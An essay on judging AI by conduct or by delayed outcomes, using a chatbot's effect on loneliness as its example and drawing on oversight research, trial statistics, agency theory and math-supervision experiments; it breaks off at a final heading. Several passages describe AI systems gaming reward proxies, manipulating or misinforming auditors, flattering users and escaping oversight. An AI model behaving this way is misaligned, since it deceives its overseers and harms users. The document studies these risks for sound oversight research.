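# Process-based and outcome-based oversight of AI when effects on people take months to appear

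## Judging an AI by its conduct or by its effects

People who train, sell or regulate an AI system can judge it by what happens to its users or by how well its behavior meets a standard. For many uses the choice hardly matters because results come quickly, as when a program runs or crashes. It matters a good deal when the results are changes in people's lives that take months to appear.

A company might update its chatbot to talk more warmly. Within days, users might rate its replies higher and come back more often. But nobody can know until months later whether the change leaves them lonelier, less lonely, or with fewer friends than they would otherwise have had. OpenAI made a similar change in November 2025, when it announced in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that ChatGPT's most-used model was now "warmer by default". When asked for help with stress, the old model went straight to a list of breathing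 exercises and walks. The new one offered much the same list, but first called the user by name and added "I've got you".

Outcome-based oversight means judging, training or regulating an AI system by the measured results of its use. For the warmer chatbot, the company would follow users for six months and keep the update only if their friendships had not weakened. Process-based oversight means judging, training or regulating the system by how it acts or reasons, without waiting for results. Conduct review is process-based oversight that checks what an AI says and does to its users against a written standard. One such standard is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Sixteen days before the warmer update, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which, according to its *Model Release Notes*, discourages language that could contribute to isolation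 or emotional reliance on the assistant. A reviewer can check a transcript against that rule the same day.

### Ought's spectrum

Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, described the distinction as a spectrum in April 2022. At the outcome-based end, developers adjust every part of a system to maximise the final result's score, and the parts need not have functions that a person could describe. At the process-based end, people break the task into steps they understand and supervise those steps directly.

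Ought expected most systems to fall between process-based and outcome-based oversight. For example, developers can tune a search engine until users give high ratings to the documents it finds. They can also write down the questions a careful person would ask to evaluate a document, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and train a small model for each question. A mixed version keeps these small models and uses user scores only to weight the questions. Similarly, an AI adviser to a business can learn from eventual returns or from what a human supervisor approves in advance. In the mixed version, it proposes only actions that look good in advance, and a forecast of long-term results is used to decide between close calls.

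The company could decide whether to keep the update that makes its chatbot warmer based on users' loneliness six months later or on what reviewers find in the chatbot's replies. It could also combine the two by having reviewers rule out unacceptable versions and then using measured results to choose among the rest.

One of Ought's two reasons for preferring process-based oversight was that it works where nobody has outcomes to learn from. Its examples were decade-long forecasts, policy and personal planning, for which it called gathering outcome data "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Outcome data are easy to gather where feedback is fast, and Ought's list of such tasks includes keeping people engaged with videos and posts and persuading them in short conversations. A developer who relies on outcomes alone will therefore tend to get systems that are good at tasks with fast feedback,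 such as holding a user's attention for an evening, rather than at tasks whose results take months to appear, such as leaving the user with friends.

The other reason to avoid outcome measures is that AI systems can game them. Developers cannspecify what they want in the long run, so they optimise proxies that do not fully separate what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system will raise its score by whatever route is easiest, and the worst cases Ought describes include compromised sensors and corrupted institutions. In a milder case, a chatbot rewarded when users score low on a loneliness questionnaire might coax them into giving cheerful answers.

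The system can still game this kind of oversight. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that if an auditor scores each proposed step, training teaches the system to get high scores from the auditor. He expects the explanations that come with each step to grow more elaborate, then gradually become manipulative, and to include disinformation where the auditor cannot check. Byrnes thinks this is much less bad than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape, which seems right. But a system could game conduct review in the same way. A chatbot could learn to mention the user's friends in every reply because reviewers like to see it, while doing nothing to help the user reconnect with them.

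### Two things called process

The word "process" covers two activities, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about the other. In its work on training models to do mathematics, OpenAI defines process supervision as feedback on each step of a chain of reasoning, and outcome supervision as feedback on the final result only. Conduct review examines how the system treats a person rather than its reasoning.

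The same check can count as a check on outcomes in one vocabulary and on conduct in the other. A developer who rewards a model only for giving the right final answer is using outcome supervision. But the answer is also something the model tells a user, so a reviewer who checks it is checking conduct, and the outcome is what happens to the user afterwards.

Even specialists have misunderstood each other about what process-based supervision means. Byrnes reports that he understood what the writer Holden Karnofsky meant by the term only after a 7,000-word comment thread. Karnofsky's version is closer to reviewing conduct than to checking steps, because an AI may think unseen for five hours as long as it has no contact with the outside world during that time and humans judge the action it then proposes.

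Results from mathematics should be applied to chatbots with care, because mathematics problems have answer keys. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compares the two kinds of feedback on problems where researchers can check immediately whether good steps accompany right answers. With the warmer chatbot, researchers have to wait months to check its effects on people.

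A user's thumbs-up is a proxy, a short-term measure used in place of a long-term outcome. Ought counts high user ratings as an outcome signal, which is correct in the training sense because users are rating the final result. But they click within seconds, so their ratings can't reflect loneliness that appears months later. The ratings aren't conduct review either, because users aren't applying a written standard.

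How much users like a model can be a misleading sign of how much it helps them. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o because the model's replies had become overly agreeable. When the company later removed GPT-4o altogether, users started petitions to bring it back. Quartz (2026) reported that some called it a best friend. The petitions are good evidence of attachment, but they don't show whether the model did people good or people had come to depend on it.

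Tests of conduct can catch problems early that such signals miss. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) made much the same change as the company in the example. They rewrote the AI's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, trained five language models on them, and asked each model factual and medical questions before and after the training. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness.

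The researchers also trained two of the models on a cold, curt rewrite of the same conversations. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that retraining alone did not cause the problem. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem. The researchers could detect it without waiting for a user to come to harm, but the experiment provides no information about loneliness because they did not follow any users.

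### Lag, diffuse effects and confounding

Lag is the time between exposure to an AI system and its first measurable effect. Suppose a user starts talking to the warmer chatbot on evenings when she used to ring a friend. After a week, nothing has changed. Months later, the friend stops ringing back, and a questionnaire would not detect an effect until then.

A diffuse effect is a small average change spread over many people, which no single case reveals. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100 users lose a close friendship over any six months, and that the update raises this to 10.5. Among a million users, the update then causes 5,000 people to lose a friendship, on top of the 100,000 who would have lost one anyway. An investigator who went through every case could not pick out the 5,000, because they look exactly like the others.

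Confounding arises when a third factor influences both the use of the AI and the outcome, so the association between them differs from the AI's actual effect. For example, a user might move to a new city, see less of his friends and talk to the chatbot more. Researchers who survey heavy and light users will count him among the heavy users and find him lonely. The chatbot will seem to have caused his loneliness, although the move caused both the loneliness and the heavier use.

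### Models change before the results arrive

Slow effects are a problem in medicine too, but a drug stays the same over a year of treatment, while a chatbot usually changes within six months. The table shows how long three OpenAI models stayed in ChatGPT and when a six-month study begun on each model's launch day would finish.

| Model | Launch | Withdrawal from ChatGPT | End of a six-month study |
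| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 9 January 2027 |

The launch date of GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and the last two withdrawal dates come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints OpenAI's notices. In every row, the study ends after the model is withdrawn, by nine days for GPT-5.5 and by two months for GPT-5.1. These gaps don't include the time needed to analyse the data.

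A model can also change before it is replaced. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality on 22 January 2026, then made its tone "more measured and grounded" on 10 February. Going by 9to5Mac's chronology and OpenAI's notes, someone who started using ChatGPT in mid-November 2025 and kept the defaults until mid-May would probably have talked to GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 in turn. If that person ended up lonelier, it would be hard to tell which of the four models had caused it.

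Releases came faster still in autumn 2026, at least in OpenAI's tools for work and coding. GPT-6 Sol reached those tools on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol began to follow on 29 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November. Some early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops and confusing responses, but Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI believed some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, a lag of days was enough to make those reviews inaccurate for the released models.

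The ordinary chat product, which matters more for loneliness, is updated more slowly. It got GPT-6 in October but did not get GPT-6.2 in November. But about three weeks after the October launch, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Two people who both report using GPT-6 may therefore have experienced rather different conduct. Exposure is also harder to record because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the model behind a reply depends on the user's plan and chosen thinking level, and ChatGPT may switch models when the user reaches a limit.

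Conduct evidence also goes out of date, but it is much easier to renew. A reviewer can run the same test conversations on a new model the day it is released. Old models sometimes remain available too. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, it left developers' API access unchanged. If standards change, reviewers can reread saved transcripts against the new text, as they could after OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 and dropped most of its detailed style guidance. But researchers cannot go back and collect loneliness scores from people in their first week with GPT-5.1.

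### The case for judging by effects

A parent who worries about a son's evenings with a chatbot wants to know whether he is all right, and cares about a transcript free of problems only as evidence of that. This is the simplest argument for judging an AI by its outcomes, and it holds however much conduct review improves.

A conduct standard is only as good as the belief that links the conduct to the effect. The rule against language that fosters emotional reliance assumes that such language does lead to reliance, and that reliance reduces a person's contact with other people. Both assumptions may well be right, but warmth might also help a lonely person through a hard period and back into social life, in which case reviewers would be marking down the replies that did the most good. The standard can also miss harm. Every reply may be kind, accurate and respectful of the user's friends while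 the user is harmed by the number of evenings spent talking to the AI, and a reviewer who reads one conversation at a time will not see it. Testing the belief requires outcome data, which arrive late and are subject to confounding.

Ought's own examples suggest that process-based oversight requires a detailed understanding of how a process produces its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its parts were well-understood modules. Nobody understands nearly as well how months of conversation with a machine affect a friendship. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes a related point about chip design. Anyone can score a finished chip by its power consumption and area, but giving feedback on the design process requires detailed expert knowledge of chip layouts. Such experts exist for chips, but it is less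 clear who they would be for companion chatbots.

Process-based oversight also faces a commercial difficulty. Ought conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it had displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on Ought's post doubted that the people who maintain a process-based system would resist pressure to optimise for results. The first results a chatbot company sees are ratings and return visits, so it would be pushed to optimise for these short-term proxies rather than the long-term outcome.

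These objections are strong against replacing outcome studies with conduct review, but weaker against reviewers who base their standards on such studies, though that depends on what the studies record. If a study had found only that users of GPT-5.1 became lonelier, the finding would have lost most of its practical use on 11 March 2026. Reviewers could still use a finding that users became lonelier when a chatbot kept urging them to stay and talk, because they could look for the same behavior in the next model.

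## What theory says about delayed, noisy and confounded signals

Researchers could test whether a chatbot makes people lonelier when it urges them to stay and talk. They would randomly give some people that chatbot and others one that lets them leave, then compare loneliness scores after six months. The number of people they need to recruit depends mostly on how small an effect they want to detect.

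### How many users a study needs

Researchers usually express an effect as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. With a small effect of d = 0.10, the average user of the clingy chatbot would be lonelier than about 54% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

With n people in each group, chance makes the difference between the averages vary by about √(2/n), its standard error. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. They get both when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives:

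n ≈ 15.7/d² people per group

To detect an effect of d = 0.10, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group to answer the final questionnaire. Detecting d = 0.05 requires about 6,300 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. Researchers who followed Character.AI users kept 37% of them. At that rate, the trial would have to recruit about 4,240 people per group for the larger effect and 17,000 for the smaller.

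Recruiting more people makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. If the loneliest users of the clingy chatbot stop answering, their group will look better off than it is. A questionnaire at the start lets researchers check whether the people who left were already different. Adjusting for those initial scores also reduces the required sample, by roughly half if first and last scores correlate at 0.7.

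Some effects are much smaller than d = 0.05. If a hypothetical update raised the share of users who lose a close friendship from 10% to 10.5%, researchers would need about 58,000 people per group to detect the change. Few universities could run a trial that large, but a company with millions of users could if enough of them answered questions about their friends.

Severe harms may be so rare that none occur in a study. If none of n people suffers the harm, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases is only about 5%. A group of 1,570 people without a single psychiatric emergency would be consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 520, or 1,900 people in a million.

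The rule is of little use when the harm also happens to people who don't use a chatbot. If 1 person in 10,000 would have an emergency anyway and the chatbot doubles that risk, researchers would need roughly 235,000 people per group to detect the increase.

The same arithmetic applies to conduct review, but large enough samples are easier to get. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no reply that encourages self-harm, such replies probably occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Developers can also generate hundreds of thousands of test conversations before a release, though these may not resemble real ones. Reviewers can recognise a dangerous reply without a comparison group.

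### Bias, variance and the cost of waiting

If reviewers use a mistaken standard, such as marking down warmth that actually helps people, reading ten times as many conversations makes their estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, includes both this kind of error and the effects of chance. It equals the squared bias plus the variance, where bias is the error that would remain however often someone repeated the measurement, and variance is the scatter due to chance.

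Suppose the company with the warmer chatbot wants to know how much its update changes loneliness. The figures in this example are invented and in standard deviations. Reviewers predict the effect from transcripts. Their predictions are off by 0.08 on average because the standard they use is partly wrong, and they vary by 0.02 because reviewers disagree, so the mean squared error is 0.08² + 0.02² = 0.0068.

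The company also runs a randomised trial with 1,570 recruits per group, of whom 581 finish. The variance is 2/581, or 0.0034, and uneven dropout adds a bias of 0.03. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, or 0.0043, so the trial is more accurate than the reviewers.

Then the company replaces the model before the results arrive. If the new model's effect typically differs from the old one's by 0.07, the trial's error in estimating the new model's effect rises to 0.0092. Conduct review is now more accurate than the trial because reviewers can read the new model's replies.

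| Source of the estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Added by model change | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct review | 0.0064 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0068 |
| Trial, model still in use | 0.0009 | 0.0034 | 0 | 0.0043 |
| Trial, model since replaced | 0.0009 | 0.0034 | 0.0049 | 0.0092 |
| Survey of 10,000 heavy and 10,000 light users | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0102 |

The better choice changes when successive models typically differ by about 0.05. It also changes if the reviewers' bias falls from 0.08 to 0.06, even when the company keeps the model. The survey has almost no variance, but it ranks last because of confounding, which more respondents would not reduce.

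 None of the four could reliably detect a true effect of 0.05, since even the best of them is typically off by 0.07.

The table leaves out the harm to users while the company waits for results. In the friendship example, if the company releases the update to a million people, 5,000 of them lose a friendship during the six-month wait. If it gives the update only to a trial group of 58,000, about 290 people do. But when an update is good for people, holding it back delays the benefit for everyone outside the trial.

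The calculation's weak point is that nobody knows the reviewers' bias without measuring outcomes. This gives the company a reason to run the trial even if it will finish too late for the model in question. The company can compare the results with the reviewers' predictions and correct the next prediction by the difference. With the figures above, the corrected review has an error of about 0.0051 instead of 0.0068, and it is ready on the day of the next release. The correction works only if the reviewers make much the same mistake about both models.

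### Learning from results alone

A trial of the whole update can show the company whether to keep it. To improve the model, developers also need to know which replies to discourage, and a loneliness score in month six doesn't contain that information. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. It may be a weaker reason to prefer feedback on each step than it seems, because Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the statistical disadvantage of outcome supervision can be fairly modest.

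In one theoretical setting, an AI takes H steps and earns a reward at each step that depends on the situation and the action. Under process supervision the data include every reward, and under outcome supervision only the total. Developers who have only totals can fit a model that scores each step, choosing the scores whose sums best match the recorded totals. They then run an ordinary learning algorithm on the data, treating these scores as recorded rewards.

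The theorem limits how wrong the fitted scores can be about a new policy, meaning a new rule for choosing actions. Up to a constant, the error in the policy's expected total reward is at most:

H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded runs, M is the number of candidate scoring models, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. If C stays the same, making runs ten times as long raises the limit about 32-fold. This growth is polynomial, while many researchers had expected the difficulty to grow exponentially.

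Jia and colleagues prove that, for situations that appear often in the data, the fitted scores can't be badly wrong at every step and still add up correctly. For the errors to cancel out, an overrated early reply would have to be offset by an underrated later one. But many different histories lead to the same situation, and what happens next doesn't depend on which of them came before. Errors before that point therefore can't keep cancelling errors after it, and large ones lead to badly predicted totals.

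The theorem has several conditions:

- The runs come independently from one fixed policy, as they would if a company logged an unchanged model talking to unrelated users.
- The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true scoring rule is among the M candidates.
- The description of each situation includes everything that affects what happens next.
- C is small enough to be useful. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the logged policy did.

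As an example of coverage, suppose the logged model chose at random between a warm and a neutral reply at each of 20 steps, and the new model is always warm. At any one step the new model gives the warm reply twice as often, so C is 2. But a sequence of 20 warm replies is about a million times as common under the new model. Jia and colleagues showed that the logged data only needs to cover single steps, not whole sequences.

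But that figure of 2 assumes that the situation at each step doesn't include the earlier replies. When a language model writes text, each situation includes everything written so far, so step coverage becomes essentially the same as sequence coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Months of conversation with someone who remembers the earlier replies look much more like this case.

Ren and Xie (2026) later measured the remaining gap in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They showed that the number of runs needed grows with H⁴ when only totals are available, compared with a known lower limit of H³ for step rewards. The difference is a factor of H, or 20 for a 20-step run. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which uses different assumptions and counts labelled examples rather than runs, estimates that step labels reduce the number needed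 by a factor of 6.7 for a 20-step chain and 21.7 for a 100-step chain. Both gaps are polynomial, so neither contradicts the theorem.

Learning from outcomes can be much harder when the outcome isn't a sum over the steps. Ren and Xie proved that if a task succeeds only when every step is right, the number of runs needed can double with each added step, even with good coverage. By their formula, the worst case takes about 262,000 runs for 20 steps and 268 million for 30. Short tasks can be hard too. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that gathers its own data and found a two-step problem that is easy with step rewards and exponentially hard without them.

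A user's wellbeing may not be a sum. One terrible reply during a crisis could outweigh months of good ones.

These theorems compare outcomes with correct step rewards, but a reviewer's mark for a warm reply may be wrong. The theorems therefore show how much developers would gain if the reviewers' standard were right, but not that conduct review teaches a model more efficiently than outcomes do.

### Late, confounded and out-of-date outcomes

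Jia and colleagues' theorem still holds when outcomes are delayed, but it can be useless when the company has to decide, because n is zero until the first users reach month six. The result also holds when random events in users' lives affect outcomes, as long as those effects average out. Ren and Xie allow for noisy outcomes that are correct on average for each run.

A long lag makes it harder to trace an outcome back to an early step. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) modelled processes, such as production lines, customer journeys and chains of reasoning, in which each later stage blurs the difference between a good and a bad start. If a fraction η of the signal survives each stage, the number of outcomes needed to judge a step grows by a factor of 1/η for every stage that follows it. With η = 0.9 and a fairly weak initial signal, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to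 about 110 stages back. With η = 0.7, the limit is 32 stages.

As an invented illustration, suppose that 90% of the signal from one bad conversation survives each week. After 26 weeks, about 6% is left, and researchers need about 15 times as many users to detect it. Intermediate checks help a great deal because each one restarts the decay. At a check after four weeks, 66% of the signal would remain. For a chatbot, the check might be a monthly count of evenings spent with friends, though this is a proxy and could itself be misleading.

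According to Emadi, Jia and colleagues' result doesn't apply to such processes because coverage gets exponentially worse as the processes get longer. His limit applies to blaming a single step, though. A chatbot that is clingy in every conversation keeps adding to the effect, so a trial may well detect the total effect even when nobody can tell which conversation caused the harm.

Confounding is more serious than delay because it violates the assumption that the outcome is correct on average for each run. For example, when a user moves to a new city, talks to the chatbot more and becomes lonely, the fitted scores will attribute the loneliness to the kinds of replies that people get when they have just moved, such as sympathy about missing friends, and data from another million users would not correct the error.

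Random assignment solves part of this problem. If the company randomly assigns users to models, both groups will have about the same share of people who have just moved, and the comparison between the models is fair. Within each group, however, people who have just moved still get more sympathy than other users. To learn whether sympathy itself does harm, the company would have to randomise how sympathetic the replies are.

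Outcomes can also provide little information about steps simply because the two are weakly related. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with models that write out their thoughts before predicting whether a solution is right. Rewarding only the prediction can teach such a model to check the steps, but the paper's guarantee weakens when steps determine success only indirectly. A chatbot's replies are only one of many influences on a person's loneliness, so they determine the outcome less directly than the steps of a proof, which almost entirely determine whether it is correct.

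Shortcuts are another source of error. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that a model will tend to learn an easy shortcut that predicts the reward in training, and that more data of the same kind won't remove the resulting errors. They also argue that checking the steps removes the shortcut, but their proof assumes that the shortcut can't produce steps that pass. That is plausible in mathematics. However, a chatbot that coaxes users into cheerful questionnaire answers might do so in sentences that any reviewer would approve.

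When the company replaces the model, the theorem's guarantee depends on coverage. If in 1% of conversations the old model urged users to stay, and the new one does so in 20%, C is at least 20. The old data remain useful, but the company needs about 20 times as many runs for the same accuracy as when C is 1. If the new model does something the old one never did, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Findings about old models are therefore most useful when researchers record which behaviors users encountered and how often, and when those behaviors varied enough for comparison.

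### Paying for behavior or for results

Economists have studied a similar choice in the workplace. In agency theory, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose goals may differ from the principal's. The principal can pay for behavior, with a salary and supervision, or for results, with a commission. AI involves at least two such relationships, because a regulator oversees a company and the company trains a model.

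Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, derived the exact condition under which imperfect information improves on a contract based on the payoff alone. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* gives the resulting rule, known as the informativeness principle, which is that a contract should include all signals that are informative about the agent's effort. By this logic, a regulator who already has loneliness scores should still read transcripts if they add any information about how much care the company took, which they probably would because loneliness is such a noisy outcome.

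Much of this theory depends on the agent's dislike of risk. A salesperson on commission loses income in a recession through no fault of their own, and the employer has to compensate them for that risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that the principal gains nothing from monitoring the agent's actions when the agent doesn't mind risk. A company that faced fines for its users' loneliness would probably mind the risk, but a model in training has no income to protect. The argument from risk therefore doesn't apply to the model, and the case for judging its behavior has to rest on the amount and quality of data needed to judge it by outcomes.

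Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered agents who have several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Strong rewards for the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest, so weaker rewards are sometimes better.

Chatbot companies are in a similar position. They are rewarded quickly for ratings and return visits, and hardly at all for users' friendships. A small penalty for loneliness, applied a year late, is unlikely to change that. A rule against urging users to stay might do more, because it removes one way of raising return visits and can be enforced without measuring friendships. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain bureaucratic constraints of this kind.

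*Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review of the field, sets out when paying for behavior should be more attractive than paying for results. Paying for behavior suits work whose results are uncertain or hard to measure within a practical amount of time, and tasks for which the principal can specify the right behavior in advance. Paying for results becomes more attractive as the principal's and agent's goals diverge.

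For companion chatbots, these considerations conflict. The results are late and uncertain, which favours judging conduct. But nobody can fully specify good companionship in advance, and a company that earns money from long conversations has different goals from its users. Both of these problems favour judging results.

The evidence that Eisenhardt reviewed mostly supports the predictions. In a study of electronics firms, difficulty in measuring results was the strongest predictor of whether a firm used its own sales force instead of outside representatives paid by results. But these studies recorded which contracts firms chose, on the assumption that firms choose efficiently, and didn't test whether those contracts worked better. They therefore offer only modest support for copying the pattern in AI oversight.

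### Ouchi's two questions

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) argued that the choice of control mechanism depends on whether the organization understands how behavior leads to the result and whether it can measure the result. He gave an example for each of the four combinations.

| | Result is measurable | Result is hard to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
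| **Link is understood** | Apollo programme: check behavior or results | Tin-can plant: check behavior |
| **Link is poorly understood** | Women's boutique: check results | Research laboratory: rely on selection, shared values and ritual |

In the tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. No one can write rules for how to be a successful fashion buyer, but the boutique can judge its buyers by counting sales and markdowns. Apollo's managers could have judged either the steps or the result, but they monitored every step because the consequences of a single failure would have been too severe.

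Different effects of AI belong in different cells. A wrong drug dose belongs in the Apollo cell, since doctors understand how it harms a patient and can often measure the harm, but nobody wants to wait for that harm to occur. Leaked private messages are closer to the tin can cell, because victims may never trace the harm to them, while everyone understands that the system should not reveal the messages. Keeping people engaged belongs in the boutique cell, because developers can count return visits even though they may not know why a reply brings people back.

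Loneliness and dependence currently fit best with Ouchi's example of the research laboratory, which may have to wait ten, twenty or fifty years to learn what a discovery was worth. The problem is milder with chatbots because researchers can measure loneliness within months, though often after the company has replaced the model. The fit also depends on who is measuring, since a company with millions of users might detect an average effect that a parent could never identify in one child.

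When both answers are no, Ouchi expected organisations to rely on what he called clan control. They select people carefully, train them in shared values and use ceremonies to reward those who display the right attitudes. Hospitals do some of this when they train doctors. An AI company could hire staff who care about users' lives outside the product, and try to train a general concern for users into the model as well as specific rules.

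Evaluation under clan control is slow, so a group can drift a long way before anyone corrects it. Clan control also works poorly when turnover is high, and chatbot models are replaced within months. Most importantly, it requires people to share goals. Ouchi thought people must either trust each other or monitor each other closely, and a regulator has little reason to assume that a company paid for engagement shares the goal of getting users to log off and see their friends.

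Conduct review can turn into a ceremony if nobody has tested whether the standard's rules protect users. A good score then shows that the company follows the rules, and perhaps that it means well, but not that users are protected. A supervisor in the tin-can plant can rely on checking the steps because people know what those steps produce.

Better measurement would make it easier to judge an AI by its effect on loneliness. For example, overseers can use surrogate indices, which combine several short-term measures to predict a long-term result. If overseers knew more about which behaviors cause harm, they could rely more on inspecting the AI's conduct, though they might still need to measure results. *Organizational Control* (Ouchi and Maguire, 1975) studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that controlling behavior and measuring output were not substitutes for each other.

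## Training experiments that reward each step or only the result

People can check both the steps of a mathematical solution and its answer, so mathematics belongs in the same cell of Ouchi's table as the Apollo programme. Researchers can therefore train one model with feedback on its steps and another with feedback on its answers, then count how many problems each gets right. Most of the direct evidence on process and outcome supervision comes from such experiments.

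### How a reward model grades a solution

Both methods often use a reward model, a second language model that grades the work of the first. An outcome reward model estimates the chance that a solution leads to the right answer. Researchers build one by having a model write many solutions, comparing each final answer with the answer key, and giving every step of a solution the same label. A process reward model estimates whether the steps so far are correct. Researchers can build one by paying people to read solutions and mark the first mistake. The steps before the mistake count as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones count as incorrect.

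Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. Slightly tidied, one model's solution was:

1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
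2. He uses 6 masks a day and "there are 2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every two days.

The answer is right, but step 2 is nonsense. An outcome reward model would learn from this solution that both steps are correct, and a process reward model would learn that only step 1 is.

Developers can use either kind of reward model to choose among finished solutions, by having the solver write n of them and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n). They can also use the scores as rewards in further training, so that the solver writes high-scoring solutions more often.

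### Similar answers, fewer bad steps

Uesato's team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, which is process supervision because the model learns from every step. Another saw only five worked solutions, then wrote its own and learned from the ones it wrote that ended in the right answer. The team also collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to train the process reward model.

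In the tests, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers picked one by majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, or with the help of a reward model. The reasoning error in the table is the percentage of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step.

| What the solver learned from | How researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answer | Reasoning error |
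| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training led to nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the model that learned from answers alone made more reasoning errors. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters read 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. That model's reasoning error rate was reported as 19.8%, but it could be anything from 7.9%, counting only errors that both raters saw, to 31.7%, counting errors that either saw.

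Final answers were similarly accurate under both methods because a wrong step in arithmetic usually produces a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also removes most bad steps. Bad steps that still lead to a right answer remain, because the answer gets the full reward anyway, as with Tyrion's 12 masks. Feedback on each step discourages those too, which improves the reasoning but can't improve an answer that was already right.

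The outcome reward model learned to check steps without being trained to. Its judgments agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the answers-only solver on this reward model's scores instead of the answer key, the solver's reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

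Outcome supervision also needed far less human input, between one and four tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with hundreds for a worked solution.

### Competition problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The researchers collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They did not use the reward models to train the solver, only to choose among the solver's solutions. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions.

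The researchers scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to 0.17. The outcome reward model was trained on only one label per solution, so it had to learn to locate errors without labels for individual steps.

OpenAI's problems were harder than DeepMind's, its solver was stronger, and it had about 80 times as many step labels. Any of these differences could explain why process supervision now also led to better answers. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method it considered safer also performed better, but it limited the claim to mathematics.

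In both studies, however, the answer key helped to produce the step labels. DeepMind's annotators had a reference solution. OpenAI sent its labellers "convincing" solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current reward model. These are the most useful solutions to label, and OpenAI could find them only because it knew the answers. A company that wanted to show its reviewers convincing but harmful conversations with the warmer chatbot would have to wait six months before it could even guess which ones they were.

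### Reasoning models go back to the answer key

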